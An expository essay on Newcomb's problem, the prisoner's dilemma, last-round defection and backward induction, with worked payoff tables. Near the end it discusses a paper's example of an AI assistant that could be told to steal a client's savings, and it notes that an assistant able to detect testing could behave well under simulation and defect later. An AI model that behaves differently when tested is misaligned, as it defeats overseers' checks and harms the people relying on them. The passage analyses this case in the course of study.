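# Newcomb problems with a last encounter: how a foreseen final defection removes the reason to cooperate earlier

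## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the pressure of later rounds

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. Game theory covers cases where the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. Each field has a well-known puzzle about passing up a sure gain. In Newcomb's problem, from decision theory, an agent can take an extra $1,000, but if another party expected it to do so, that party has already withheld $1,000,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, each of two agents gains by refusing to help the other, but if both refuse, both finish worse off than if both had helped.

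When the parties to either puzzle will meet again, an agent has a reason to forgo the small gain now, because taking it may leave the agent worse off later. That reason is absent from a last encounter, after which nobody can respond to what the agent did. A party who knows which encounter is the last may expect the agent to take the gain there, and may withhold its trust beforehand. The same reasoning may then apply to the encounter before the last one, and to the encounter before that. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about how far back it applies. Their arguments build on a single play of each puzzle.

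### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem named after him, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

A predictor, meaning a party that acts first on a forecast of what the agent will do, has already dealt with the opaque box. It put in the million if it forecast one-boxing, and it put in nothing if it forecast two-boxing. Its forecasts are reliable. The agent knows all this, and it also knows that nothing it does now can alter what is in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the standard table of results:

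| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column, because the agent gets the clear box's money whether the opaque box is full or empty. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, so on this argument the agent should take both boxes.

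The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's accuracy. An agent that takes both boxes will probably find that the predictor saw it coming. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose that it is the same for both choices. The expected value of each choice, given that the agent makes it, is then:

- One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000

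The two amounts are equal when *p* × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000, that is, when *p* = 0.5005. Once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, one-boxing has the higher expected value. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work through the case of a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and get $900,000 for one box against $101,000 for two. With a predictor no better than a coin toss, two-boxing leads by $501,000 to $500,000. (The cut-off assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. If a second thousand matters less than the first, the figure moves.)

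Opinion has stayed divided. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, included Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Of these readers, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

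### Causal and evidential decision theory

Both sides accept the table. They disagree about which probabilities to combine with it.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome, weighing each outcome by its probability given the act. Learning that one is about to take a single box is very good news, because the million is then probably there. The calculation with *p* above weighs outcomes in this way, so evidential decision theory favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

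Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. The choice has no effect on the opaque box, so the probability that the box is full, *q*, must be the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. Causal decision theorists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that two-boxing is better even when the predictor is certain to be right.

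Nozick supported two-boxing with a story about inheritance, which he retold in Gardner's column. A man does not know which of two candidates is his father. One died in his thirties of a painful hereditary disease, and the gene for that disease also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player. But choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball to have better news about his health. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since a choice of career cannot change who someone's father is. He cautioned that a parallel case proves little by itself, and that whoever offers one must also explain why people find it so much easier than the original.

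One-boxers reply that people who take one box usually leave with $1 million and people who take both usually leave with $1,000, so it seems odd to call the poorer group the rational one. Causal decision theorists answer that the situation happens to reward irrational choices, and that each one-boxer would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. Some of them concede that an agent that expects to meet a predictor has good causal reason to turn itself into a one-boxer in advance, because a settled disposition can influence a forecast that the predictor hasn't made yet. Once the agent is in front of the boxes, it is too late to do this because the forecast has already been made.

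### The prisoner's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the dilemma to 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each leniency for a confession. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

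The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means giving something up to benefit the other player, and defecting means refusing to. In the version below, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent's points come first in each cell.

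| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so the agent can choose it from its own payoffs alone, without guessing what the partner will do. The partner is in the same position. If both reason this way, they get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

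Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. Players who take turns exploiting each other also do worse than they would by cooperating, since alternating between 5 and 0 gives each an average of 2.5 instead of 3.

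### Lewis's argument that the two puzzles are one

Several writers in the 1970s noticed that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are similar, since both raise the question of whether to trust an argument from dominance. The philosopher David Lewis went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), arguing that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

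He began by changing the prizes. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand. The result is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which each prisoner's possible winnings match the four amounts in Newcomb's table. Lewis then described a prisoner's situation in three conditions:

1. The prisoner can take a thousand or leave it.
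2. The prisoner may also get a million, but nothing he does now has any effect on whether he gets it.
3. He gets the million if and only if the other prisoner does not take his thousand.

In Newcomb's problem, conditions 1 and 2 also hold for the agent. Only condition 3 differs, because the million depends on a forecast that the agent will leave the thousand. Lewis had to show that this difference is superficial.

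He did so by asking which features of the forecast are essential to the problem. The forecast can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the agent cannot influence it. Making it early is only a convenient way to guarantee this. It is also enough to run some process whose result could justify a forecast and let that result determine the money, so nobody has to form a belief about the agent. One obvious process is to put a replica of the agent, perhaps a crude one, in a replica of the situation and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person who faces the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

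The replica can be crude because the accuracy threshold is low. Lewis averaged the agent's confidence in a correct prediction given each act, taking the thousand or leaving it. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, leaving the thousand has the higher expected value conditional on the act when that average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* = 0.001, the threshold is again 0.5005.

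When the stakes are smaller, the partner must resemble the agent more closely for cooperation to be worthwhile. In the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let *p* be the probability that the partner makes the same move as the agent. Cooperation is then worth 3*p*, and defection is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperation is worth more only when *p* exceeds 5/7, about 71%. With Lewis's million at stake, a probability slightly above 50% would be enough.

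Lewis held that one-boxing is cooperating and two-boxing is defecting, and that anyone who accepts an argument in one puzzle should accept it in the other. He favoured two-boxing and defecting, however alike the two prisoners might be.

Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintained that only some prisoner's dilemmas are side-by-side Newcomb problems. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reconstructs Sobel's counterexample from a 1985 paper. In it, a prisoner is nearly certain of his own choice and, on separate grounds, nearly certain that his partner will choose the same. If he did choose differently, he would therefore have no reason to expect his partner to do the same. Badici accepts the example but denies that it damages Lewis's view, because Lewis's replicas must reason alike, not just act alike. Sobel and Badici agree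 that when partners do reason alike, their dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems.

### Future pressure

In a single play, an agent that follows causal decision theory has no reason to take only one box in Newcomb's problem or to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A second meeting can give it a reason, because if the partner sees today's move and responds to it tomorrow, today's move affects tomorrow's payoff, and causal decision theorists count that effect like any other. In a note on the repeated dilemma, Schmidtz and Wright observe that an agent's cooperation may cause the partner to cooperate, and that it is right to cooperate as long as the partner does so in return and would answer defection with defection.

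Future pressure is the incentive to cooperate now because of how others will respond later. Game theorists often call it the "shadow of the future". The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments between strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, treated it as central to his results. Axelrod (1992) wrote in *Citation Classic Commentary* that cooperation through reciprocity can emerge among egoists and remain stable, provided that this shadow is long enough.

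A small example shows what "long enough" means. Suppose that the partner cooperates until the agent defects, and defects in every round after that. By defecting today the agent gets 5 where it would have had 3, a gain of 2. In each later round it gets 1 where it would have had 3, a loss of 2. If one round remains after today, the gain and the loss cancel. If two rounds remain, the agent gives up 4 points to gain 2. Over ten rounds the sums are as follows, for an agent that keeps defecting once it has started:

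| First defection | Gain in that round | Rounds still to come | Loss in those rounds | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Round 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| Round 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Round 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Never | 0 | – | 0 | 30 |

The gain from defecting is the same in every round, but the loss shrinks as fewer rounds remain. Through round 8, the agent does better to cooperate. If it first defects in round 9, it scores 30 points, the same as if it never defects and 2 fewer than if it waits until round 10, when there are no later rounds in which to lose points. Later rounds can also matter in Newcomb's problem. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, recommends taking one box when the problem recurs indefinitely and both boxes when it occurs only once.

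All these totals assume a patient partner, one that cooperates through round 10 unless the agent defects first. But the partner has the same payoffs and can also count the rounds, so it too would gain 2 by defecting in round 10, and it can work out that the agent will be tempted to do the same. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) left the number of meetings in their model open. They noted that if the number were known, defecting would be best at the last meeting, therefore at the one before it, and so on back to the first. If both parties can see from the start that round 10 is the last, what reason do they have to cooperate in rounds 1 to 9?

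## The last encounter: why a foreseen defection costs the agent in advance

The case against cooperating in the early rounds starts from the final round, after which nobody can respond. This round is easier to understand on its own. In philosophers' examples of it, the two parties act in turn. One party decides whether to help the agent based on a forecast of whether the agent will reciprocate. The agent decides whether to reciprocate only after receiving the help, and the two then have no further dealings.

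### Hume's two farmers

David Hume gave an early example in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours grow corn. One crop is ripe today and the other will be ripe tomorrow, and both farmers would gain by helping each other with the harvest. The farmer with the late crop has to work first and hope that his neighbour returns the favour the next day. Hume speaks as the late farmer: "I have no kindness for you, and know you have as little for me." He doesn't expect his neighbour to repay him out of gratitude, so he stays at home. His neighbour treats him the same way, and both lose their harvests.

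The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the farmer's dilemma and gives it the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the late farmer can reason as follows:

1. If he helps, the early farmer will get 3 by repaying and 5 by not repaying. The early farmer will not repay, and the late farmer will end up with 0.
2. If he does not help, the early farmer will get 0 by helping anyway and 1 by refusing. The early farmer will refuse, and the late farmer will end up with 1.
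3. Since 1 is more than 0, the late farmer does not help, and each of them gets 1.

The early farmer loses his neighbour's help because the neighbour expects a defection that he never gets the chance to commit. Help would have raised his payoff from 1 to 5, a gain of 4, and repaying it would have cost him only 2. By the time his neighbour's corn is ripe, he can't put this right, because he has received no help to repay.

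Hume's farmers will still be neighbours next year, so theirs is not strictly a last encounter. Gauthier (1994) makes it one in *Assure and Threaten*. In his version, the farmer whose crop ripens first is selling up after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the community again. If he were staying, he would have to worry that refusing to help would leave him shunned by his neighbours and harvesting alone in later years. Since he is leaving, helping after his own crop is in would take work and bring him nothing. Both farmers know this, so the neighbour leaves him to harvest alone.

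### Parfit's hitchhiker

In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He cannot pay until they arrive. The driver can act as a forecaster because the man cannot lie convincingly. A blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night.

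Suppose the fare is 100, the trip costs the driver 20, and a night in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing 500. If *p* is the probability that the traveller will pay, stopping is worth 100*p* − 20 to the driver and driving on is worth 0, so she stops only if *p* is above 20%.

| | Traveller | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driver does not stop | −500 | 0 |
| Driver stops, traveller pays | −100 | +80 |
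| Driver stops, traveller does not pay | 0 | −20 |

Once the traveller is home, only the last two rows are possible, and he is 100 better off if he keeps the money. The driver foresees this and expects to lose 20 by stopping, so the driver doesn't stop, which is the first row. The traveller ends up 400 worse off than if he had got the ride and paid for it, and the driver misses a profit of 80.

The driver's forecast has to be fairly accurate before she refuses him a ride, because the fare is large compared with the cost of the trip. Suppose that half of all stranded travellers would pay, and that she judges 70% of each kind correctly. Of the travellers who look dishonest to her, 30% would in fact pay. That is more than the 20% she needs to break even, so she stops for them too. She refuses travellers who look dishonest only when her accuracy exceeds 80%. If the trip cost her 50 instead of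 20, she would refuse them at any accuracy above 50%.

In a later version with higher stakes, from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the traveller will die without a ride, which counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The fare is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally accurate about travellers who would pay and travellers who would refuse, one who would pay loses $10,990 on average, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that she misjudges him, while one who would refuse loses $990,000. The online article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces, provided that the traveller values the change in his chances of survival at more than $1,000.

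The driver is a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem, and the amounts are the same. Yudkowsky and Soares match the story to a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. Being rescued corresponds to finding the million, and paying the fare to leaving the thousand.

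The transparency changes what evidential decision theory recommends. In the standard problem it favours one-boxing, because taking one box is good news about a million that the agent cannot see. A traveller who has reached the city already knows that the driver rescued him, so paying would bring no further good news. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore both advise him to keep the money, and a driver who can foresee this will leave followers of either theory in the desert. (Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, on which he should pay.)

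### Being last and being foreseen

The travellers in these stories are in trouble because they will have no later dealings with the driver or anyone who hears from her, and the driver foresees what they will do. Either condition can hold without the other. The table shows what happens in each case to a traveller who pays only when it is in his own later interest.

| | Driver cannot foresee his choice | Driver foresees his choice |
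|---|---|---|
| He will need other rides | If she stops, he pays to protect those rides | She expects payment and stops, and he pays |
| He will never need another ride | If she stops, he keeps the 100 and she loses 20 | She drives on, and he loses 500 |

If the traveller will need other rides, he can lose more by refusing to pay than he saves. Suppose that drivers talk to one another, that he will break down once more, and that the later driver will stop for him only if he pays today. Refusing saves him 100 now, but he later loses 500 by spending a night in the desert instead of paying a fare of 100. The extra loss of 400 is greater than the saving, so he pays. It does him no harm if today's driver can foresee this choice, and it may help him, since a driver who had no idea what he would do might have left him there.

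If this is the passenger's last ride and the driver cannot foresee his choice, the passenger profits from defecting, because he gets home for nothing and nobody can punish him later. Gauthier accepts that an insincere assurance sometimes works, and limits his argument to situations where an agent can expect to do better by being sincere.

A driver who cannot tell one traveller from another can decide whether to stop based on how travellers behave on average. If 70% of them pay, she earns 50 per trip on average and can afford to stop for everyone, though the defectors then travel at drivers' expense. If fewer than 20% pay, she should stop for nobody, and even the travellers who would have paid spend the night in the desert because she cannot forecast what each one will do.

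The traveller's readiness to defect hurts him only when the ride is his last and the driver foresees his choice. He will have no reason to pay once the ride is over, and the driver, who knows this, refuses to take him.

### Why a sincere promise may not help

Parfit considers the objection that the traveller could escape by deciding, there in the desert, to pay. This decision would be good for him, because the driver would see that he meant to keep his promise and would take him home. Parfit replies, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The traveller knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what is worse for him. He could decide to pay only if he believed that he was not that kind of person.

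Gauthier argues that the farmer bound for Florida faces the same obstacle. To give a sincere assurance, a person must intend to do what he says and believe that he will do it. The farmer expects to have sufficient reason not to return the help and regards himself as rational, so he cannot sincerely say that he will return it. An insincere assurance won't work either, because he is a poor deceiver and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity.

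Perhaps the farmer could temporarily convince himself that returning the help would be rational, so that his assurance would be sincere. But if he had arranged to change his view after the harvest, Gauthier argues, his neighbour could presumably work that out, and the assurance would be useless. The driver in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* guards against this trick. She asks the traveller whether he is trying to think one thing now, knowing that he will probably think something else in the city, and she watches his face as he answers. She needs to predict whether he will pay, and his present intention is evidence of that only to the extent that it will last.

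Hume explained why promises work in ordinary life. A bare resolution only declares the motives a person already has, but a promise adds a new one, because anyone who breaks it must expect never to be trusted again. This future pressure can bind farmers who will need each other next year, but not a farmer who is leaving for good.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain people who have no coercive power to fear. Where no such power exists, he thought, any reasonable suspicion makes an agreement of this kind void. He therefore relied on force to secure such agreements. A court that took more than 100 from a traveller who failed to pay would solve the driver's problem. Paying would then be the traveller's best choice even at the end of his last ride, and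 the driver could foresee that he would pay.

A lasting disposition to keep promises would have the same effect without a court, and Parfit says the traveller would have been better off with such a disposition. Whether it is rational to act on it once the ride is over is a separate dispute.

Another remedy is to settle the final choice in advance and let the other party inspect it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has $100,000 in savings and a company offers to manage the money with an AI assistant. If the company is honest, the arrangement earns $50,000, which the two split evenly. But the company can instead instruct the assistant to take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and turns the offer down.

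The company then shares some of the assistant's source code, so Alice can spend $7,000 to have a programmer run a copy and learn what the assistant will do. There is still an equilibrium in which Alice expects the company to cheat and refuses without checking. But there is now another in which the company cheats with a probability of only 7%, and Alice pays for the check five times in six and otherwise trusts the company without checking.

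Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. A check saves Alice $100,000 if the company was going to cheat, so at a 7% risk of cheating it is worth the $7,000 it costs. The company earns $25,000 by being honest, and if it cheats, it has a one in six chance of taking $150,000, which is also worth $25,000. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she had refused, and the company is $25,000 better off.

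Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant either cannot tell whether it is running in a test or cannot act on that knowledge. If it could behave well in the test and take the money afterwards, Alice would learn no more from the test than the driver learns from the traveller's promise.

### When nobody moves first

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the players choose at the same time, and forecasting the other player's move matters much less, because defecting gives a higher payoff against either move. A partner that cares only about its own payoff and reasons causally will therefore defect, so an agent known to be a reliable cooperator gets 0 in a last encounter of this kind.

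Hume's late farmer is in a different position, because his best move depends on how his neighbour would respond. If he could rely on the neighbour to return help, he would get 3 by helping and 1 by staying at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither farmer has a dominant option once the early farmer's possible plans include copying what the late farmer does. The late farmer would be glad to cooperate and lacks only a reason to trust his neighbour. A farmer known to return help would therefore get it even in the last harvest of his life.

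Taking turns does not cause trouble by itself either. In the stag hunt, another standard game, each hunter would rather hunt a stag with the other than go after a hare alone. If one does his part on the first day, the other has good reason to do hers on the second. The first hunter can foresee this, so he can safely begin. The farmers fail to cooperate because the early farmer, unlike the second hunter, gains by letting his neighbour down.

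The last round of a ten-round dilemma is a simultaneous game, so the partner doesn't need to forecast the agent's move in order to defect. If both players defect in round 10 after nine rounds of cooperation, each gets 28 points, 2 fewer than if they had cooperated throughout. In round 9, the partner has to forecast whether cooperating could still affect what the agent does in round 10.

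## The argument from the last round back to the first

A player who cooperates in round 9 scores fewer points in that round than by defecting, so cooperating is worthwhile only if it changes what the other player does in round 10. If both players will defect in round 10 whatever happens, cooperating can't change that, and round 9 is in effect another last encounter. Game theorists extend this reasoning by backward induction. They solve the last round first, then the round before it given that solution, and so on to the first. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose length both players know, this reasoning leads both to defect in all ten rounds.

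Starting from the end also keeps the problem manageable, because the last round has only two moves to compare. A strategy for the whole repeated game has to cover every course that play might take. Rasmussen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, reports that each player has over two billion strategies when the dilemma lasts five rounds. On the same count, the number of strategies for ten rounds is 308 digits long, so nobody could compare them one by one.

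### The proof

Suppose that each player sees all earlier moves and wants as many points as possible for itself over the ten rounds.

1. In round 10, nobody can change the points from earlier rounds. What remains is a single prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better against either move. Both therefore defect, whatever happened in rounds 1 to 9, and each gets 1.
2. In round 9, each player can count on 1 point from round 10, whatever the two of them do now. With that point added, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 6, 4, 2 and 1. Defecting is still better by 2 if the other player cooperates and by 1 if the other player defects. Both therefore defect, whatever happened in rounds 1 to 8.
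3. In round 8, each player can count on 2 points from the last two rounds. The payoffs become 7, 5, 3 and 2, and both players defect again.
4. The same step works for every earlier round. In round 1, each player can count on 9 points from the rest of the game, and once more defecting is better by 2 or by 1.

The table gives the agent's points from the round in question to the end of the game.

| | Agent defects alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | Agent cooperates alone |
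|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Round 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Round 1 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 |

Each row is the single dilemma with the same amount added to every payoff, so the agent has no more reason to cooperate in any row than in the single dilemma.

The proof depends on showing that both players defect in round 10 after every possible history. If they would defect only after an earlier defection, and would cooperate after nine rounds of cooperation, then an agent who defected in round 9 would lose the other player's cooperation in round 10, and might do better to cooperate. But the payoffs in round 10 are the same whatever happened earlier. A player who would defect after one history would therefore defect after any other, so cooperating in round 9 cannot secure cooperation in round 10.

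Making the game longer doesn't restore the reason to cooperate. In a hundred-round dilemma, the same steps lead both players to defect in every round and finish with 100 points each, when they could have had 300 each by cooperating. The result holds however patient the players are. Dall'Ara, in *Repeated Games with Observable Actions*, states it for players who give later rounds full weight, reduced weight or none.

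### The competition to defect first

The players can also end up defecting in every round because each tries to defect before the other. Suppose each plans to cooperate until a certain round and defect from then on. If one defects sooner, the other will defect in every round after that. The table compares the outcome when both plan to start defecting in the same round with the outcome when the agent starts one round earlier.

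| Both plan to defect from | Each player gets | Agent gets by starting one round earlier | Partner then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 32 | 27 |
| Round 10 | 28 | 30 | 25 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 28 | 23 |
| Round 8 | 24 | 26 | 21 |
| Round 5 | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| Round 2 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Round 1 | 10 | – | – |

Starting to defect one round earlier always gains the agent 2 points. In that round it gets 5 instead of 3 and its partner gets 0 instead of 3, and in later rounds both players were going to defect anyway. Starting two rounds earlier would leave the agent no better off than not starting early, because losing a round of mutual cooperation would cancel the gain.

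The partner can make the same calculation and also start defecting a round earlier. Once both do, one round of mutual cooperation becomes mutual defection, and each player is 2 points worse off. Nine such steps take them from 28 points each to 10. The process stops when both defect from round 1, because there is no earlier round.

Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, similarly describe backward induction as a process that eliminates strategies step by step until only defection from the first round remains. A player who stops partway through the process reaches a different conclusion. Against a partner who will start defecting in round 8, the best reply is to start in round 7, which earns 26 points, whereas starting in round 1 would earn 14. The agent has reason to defect from round 1 only if it expects the partner to keep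 moving its own first defection earlier too.

### Playing against tit for tat

In a single dilemma, defecting is the better move whatever the partner does, but in the repeated game constant defection is not the best strategy against every partner. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against a partner who does this for all ten rounds, the agent does best by defecting only in round 10. This earns 32 points, as it did with the patient partner in the earlier ten-round example, while constant defection earns 14.

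These figures don't contradict the proof, because a partner who plays tit for tat is not doing as well as it could. If the agent has cooperated in round 9, tit for tat requires the partner to cooperate in round 10, where defecting would bring it more. Rasmussen notes that always defecting is not a dominant strategy in the repeated game, since other strategies do better against opponents who play suboptimally. The agent can use backward induction to work out what to do against a partner who also reasons that way. So in the ten-round game the agent needs a view of how its partner thinks as well as knowledge of its own payoffs, which would be enough in the single dilemma.

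### Why threats and promises cannot rescue cooperation

The step-by-step proof assumes that players make their best move at every point of the game, including points they will never reach. A pair of strategies that meets this requirement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium from every possible point onwards. The economist Reinhard Selten defined the idea in 1975. Constant defection by both players is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the ten-round dilemma.

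An ordinary Nash equilibrium has no such requirement for points that the players never reach, so it can include a threat that a player would be foolish to carry out, as long as the threat works and the player never has to. Perhaps the players could cooperate if each relied on such a threat.

Empty threats do make a difference in some games. In Selten's chain-store paradox, as Rasmussen presents it, a chain with shops in 20 markets faces a possible competitor in each market in turn. Fighting a competitor costs the chain more than sharing the market, but it might deter later competitors. In the twentieth market there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share. A fight in the nineteenth market would therefore achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, so every competitor enters. In another Nash equilibrium, the chain would fight every entrant and all the competitors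 stay out. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the chain never has to carry out its threat. Backward induction excludes this equilibrium because a competitor who did enter would find that the chain preferred to share.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no such second outcome. In every Nash equilibrium, both players defect in every round they actually play. To see why, suppose somebody cooperates during actual play in some equilibrium. Take the last round in which this happens, say round 7, and suppose the agent cooperates in it.

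1. In rounds 8, 9 and 10 both players defect, so the agent gets 1 point in each.
2. If the agent switches to defecting in round 7, it gains 2 points if the partner cooperates there and 1 point if the partner defects.
3. The partner may react in rounds 8 to 10. But an agent that defects in those rounds gets at least 1 point in each, whatever the partner does, and 1 point in each is all that it was getting before.
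4. The switch therefore leaves the agent better off, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to any other round and to the partner. Dall'Ara's version of the proof also covers players who choose their moves at random. Punishment fails because the partner can punish only by defecting, and after the last act of cooperation the partner was going to defect anyway.

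A Nash equilibrium can still include a plan to cooperate that is never carried out. Suppose that the agent always defects, and that the partner plans to defect in the first nine rounds and to cooperate in round 10 only if the agent has cooperated in all nine. To get the partner to cooperate, the agent would have to score 0 in each of the first nine rounds. It could then score 5 in the last, but it scores 10 in total by always defecting. The agent therefore has no reason to change its strategy, the partner never cooperates, and both players get 10 points.

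Dall'Ara also constructs a game showing that this result depends on the payoffs of the dilemma. With suitable numbers, the game can be read as a story about tribute. In each round, a weak player may pay tribute, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and gives a strong player 2. At the same time, the strong player may attack, which lowers its own payoff by 1. An attack lowers the weak player's payoff by 1 if it has paid in that round and by 3 if it has not. In a single round, the strong player always does better by not attacking, so the only equilibrium is no tribute and no attack. Over two rounds, however, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the weak player pays in the first round because the strong player threatens to attack in the second if it doesn't. By refusing, the weak player would gain 1 now and lose at least 2 later. The threat is empty, since attacking in the final round would lower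 the strong player's payoff by 1 and achieve nothing. It can still support an equilibrium because an attack can leave the weak player with less than it would get if there were no tribute and no attack. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner cannot push a defector below the 1 point that mutual defection gives.

Binding commitments do not help the players if they make them at the same moment. Rasmussen notes that if each had to choose a full strategy before round 1 and stick to it, the outcome would still be constant defection, because although a bound player could carry out threats that backward induction excludes, none of those threats supports cooperation here. The result can change if one player commits first and the other sees the commitment. Suppose that each may choose only the round in which it will start to defect, and that, as before, it starts earlier if the other player defects first.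 The leader's best choice is never to defect first. The follower then cooperates for nine rounds and defects in round 10, getting 32 points to the leader's 27. If the leader instead planned to defect from round 10, the follower would start in round 9, and the leader would get only 25.

### Luce and Raiffa, and the premises of the argument

The usual source for the argument is *Games and Decisions* (1957), a textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Sugden (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games*, credits them with presenting it and writes that its formal validity has been widely accepted ever since. The idea is older than their book. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and John Nash commented on a draft of their report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash treated unconditional defection as the equilibrium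 of the hundred-round game but doubted that people could reason backwards through so many moves.

Luce and Raiffa did not expect people to follow the argument either. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, gives the name "Luce and Raiffa conjecture" to the idea that reasonable people will cooperate if the game is repeated. Anyone who accepts the proof and still thinks that cooperation is reasonable has to find a fault in what the proof assumes. It has six premises:

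1. The last round brings defection. Both players defect there, whatever has happened before.
2. The players foresee this defection while they still have rounds to play.
3. The foresight carries back through every round. In round 8, for example, a player must expect that the other will still foresee the final defection when they reach round 9.
4. The players know from the start which round is the last.
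5. Neither player doubts the other's motives. Each is sure that the other wants only as many points as possible for itself.
6. The single round has only one equilibrium.

For players who care only about their own points and reason causally, premise 1 follows from the payoff table. Premises 2 and 3 concern what the players believe about each other. Premise 3 requires much more than premise 2, because a player in round 9 has to foresee one defection, while a player in round 1 has to be confident about a chain of nine expectations, each about the next.

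Premise 4 gives the induction its starting point, which it would lack if there were always a good enough chance of another round. Under premise 5, the agent cannot hope that its partner has some independent reason to reward cooperation. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), by the economist David Kreps and three colleagues, shows how uncertainty about a player's options, motives or behaviour can make early cooperation rational.

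Premise 6 is easy to overlook because it is true of the prisoner's dilemma and the proof uses it without stating it. In games where it is false, a known last round does not necessarily prevent cooperation.

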